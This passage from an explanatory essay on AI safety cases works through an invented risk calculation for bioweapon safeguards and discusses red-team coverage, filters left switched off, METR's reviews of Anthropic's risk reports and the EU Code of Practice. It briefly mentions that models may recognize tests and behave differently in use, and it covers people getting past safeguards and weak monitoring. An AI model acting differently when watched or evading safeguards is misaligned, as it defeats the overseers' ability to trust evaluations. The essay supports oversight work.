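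extra harm = attempts × damage per success × (average chance of success with the guarded model − average chance with no AI)

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 20 people a year make a serious attempt, and that each success causes $1 billion of damage. An unguarded model gives an attacker no chance of success after two weeks, 0.1 percent after one month and 1 percent after two. With safeguards that make everything take four times as long, the chances are:

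| Time before giving up | Attempts | No AI | Unguarded model | Guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 12 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 months | 6 | 0.1% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 8 months | 2 | 0.5% | 10% | 1% |

Multiplying the attempts by the chances gives the expected number of successes per year:

no AI = 6 × 0.001 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.016

unguarded model = 12 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.56

guarded model = 6 × 0.001 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.026

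The guarded model adds 0.01 successes, or $10 million of damage a year, while the unguarded model would add $544 million. If the developer's limit is $50 million, it can release the model only with its safeguards.

Changing one input at a time by a factor of three shows which of them the answer depends on most:

| Change | Extra damage per year |
|---|---|
| None | $10 million |
| Three times as many attempts | $30 million |
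| Three times the damage per success | $30 million |
| Unguarded model gives three times the chance of success | $62 million |
| Safeguards take a third as long to get past | $136 million |

The time needed to get past the safeguards matters most because the chance of success rises steeply with each useful month of work, so the red team's measurement of that time is the most important one to get right. It would matter less if the chance of success rose more gradually.

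A developer can measure how many hours a tester works, but nobody can measure how many people will try to make a biological weapon next year or how much damage one would do. If both of those estimates were ten times too low, the extra damage would be $1 billion instead of $10 million. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and argue that it is generally better than having no model. That seems right as long as the developer uses the model to find weak points and doesn't treat the $10 million as a measurement.

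### A month to respond

The estimate can go out of date as soon as the public gets access, so in the example the red team keeps working after release and also looks for weaknesses that other people have found and shared. If the updated estimate suggests that the risk is about to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model.

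Clymer and colleagues chose the month arbitrarily but checked it with a simulation in which the safeguards suddenly stop working. The risk took three months to reach the limit, because novices need time to use the model's answers. A developer that responds within a month would therefore be in time.

A month is much too long for hacking, because a model like GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a network within a day. Clymer and colleagues concede that their method is hard to apply when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, and leave fast-moving attacks as an open problem. The example fits a biological weapon, which takes a novice months to make, far better than it fits the login page, where the criminal needs one correct answer.

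### Small red teams and quiet years

Even for slow attacks, a red team can miss weaknesses that users later find. Suppose that one person in 1,000 could find a general way past the safeguards. A red team of 20 ordinary people would have a 98 percent chance of including no such person (0.999²⁰ = 0.98). If professional testers are ten times as likely to succeed, the chance of missing the weakness is still 82 percent. After release, 10,000 curious users would include about ten people who could find it, and any of them could publish it. Rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses helps because it enlarges the red team, but a criminal who finds one may be offered more for it elsewhere.

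Experience after release is also weak evidence about rare disasters. With the invented numbers, the chance of a year without a successful attack is 97 percent if the safeguards work. If they don't work at all, it is

0.99¹² × 0.96⁶ × 0.9² = 0.56

A year without incidents is the most likely outcome either way, so a developer who took it as proof of safety would repeat the Nimrod mistake. Outside reviewers can also rely on this kind of evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found several of the supporting claims weak but agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the model's first weeks of use had been uneventful. Those weeks are good evidence against frequent harm but weak evidence against an event expected once in decades.

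A safety case also depends on the safeguards being switched on. Clymer and colleagues support this claim with the developer's own commitments and the judgment that outsiders are unlikely to be able to remove the safeguards. But a developer can leave them off by mistake, as Anthropic did. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats from May 2025 to April 2026.

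Anthropic did not notice the gap for eleven months, and a promise to respond within one month of noticing would not have helped during that time. The gap affected contractors, so fewer people could have exploited it than a gap in the public product. Even so, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low".

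Searches of old records can also miss incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts for break-ins and found three. It found a fourth only after coming across transcripts that the search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found no other case as serious. The wider search is much better evidence, although Anthropic relied on Claude to review the transcripts that an automated first scan had flagged.

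### What an outside reviewer can find

The developer writes its own safety case and usually wants to release the product. This conflict of interest is hard to avoid because nobody else knows the system as well. Outsiders can check the argument, but the Nimrod's independent adviser did not prevent a bad safety case.

Anthropic has published arguments that resemble safety cases. The misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) numbers its eight main claims and lists limitations. One limitation is that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, in which case their behavior in tests might not show how they behave in use. The section also includes a review by Claude, which is not an independent reviewer because it is Anthropic's own model.

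In October, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The review shows what an outsider can learn from a developer's written argument, though it is not evidence about safeguards against criminals. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

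The difference in reasons matters more than the agreement. If the risk is low because models have limited skill, the conclusion will no longer hold once they improve, as has already happened with hacking. The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence had suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto or redact the review. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

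METR has also disagreed publicly with Anthropic. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

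METR had much more access for the November work. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The redactions may be justified, but they mean readers have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see, instead of trusting Anthropic's.

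In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, as Akinai (2026) reported for a Japanese news site. Staff with this access could notice a switched-off filter much sooner than someone who only reads the finished report.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued in September that METR could not do this job. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and notes that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. The October review shows that METR can still reach unwelcome conclusions. But Gyges is right about authority, because a reviewer who finds a safety case inadequate cannot stop the release.

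### Justifying a release in the European Union

A regulator can have that authority. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Before putting such a model on the market, a developer that signs the code must give the Commission's AI Office a report that includes:

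- a detailed justification for why the model's risks are acceptable, with a safety margin
- the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, including any influence from outside evaluators

The safety margin has to allow for tests that underestimate a model's skill and for people who get around its safeguards. If the risks are not acceptable, the developer must reduce them before proceeding, by restricting or withdrawing the model if necessary.

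Requiring developers to state when their argument would fail is a good defence against the Nimrod mistake. A company relying on its model's lack of skill in 2024 would have had to describe the test result that would invalidate the argument. The code is weaker on how much risk is acceptable. Developers must define measurable levels of risk and explain how they use them, but they choose the levels themselves. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but a rating such as "moderate" can be enough. A developer could therefore comply without attempting a calculation like Clymer and colleagues'.

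Signatories must also arrange independent testing before release. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions, one for models similarly safe to one already shown to comply and one for developers who cannot find a qualified evaluator. After release, signatories must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They normally may not delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days, which gives those evaluators a stronger position than METR had in October.

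The code is voluntary, and a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. The code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission enforces the Act and, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), can demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls from August 2, 2026. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To use these powers against a weak safety case, the AI Office needs staff who can find the weakness, and confidentiality rules limit how much the public can help them.
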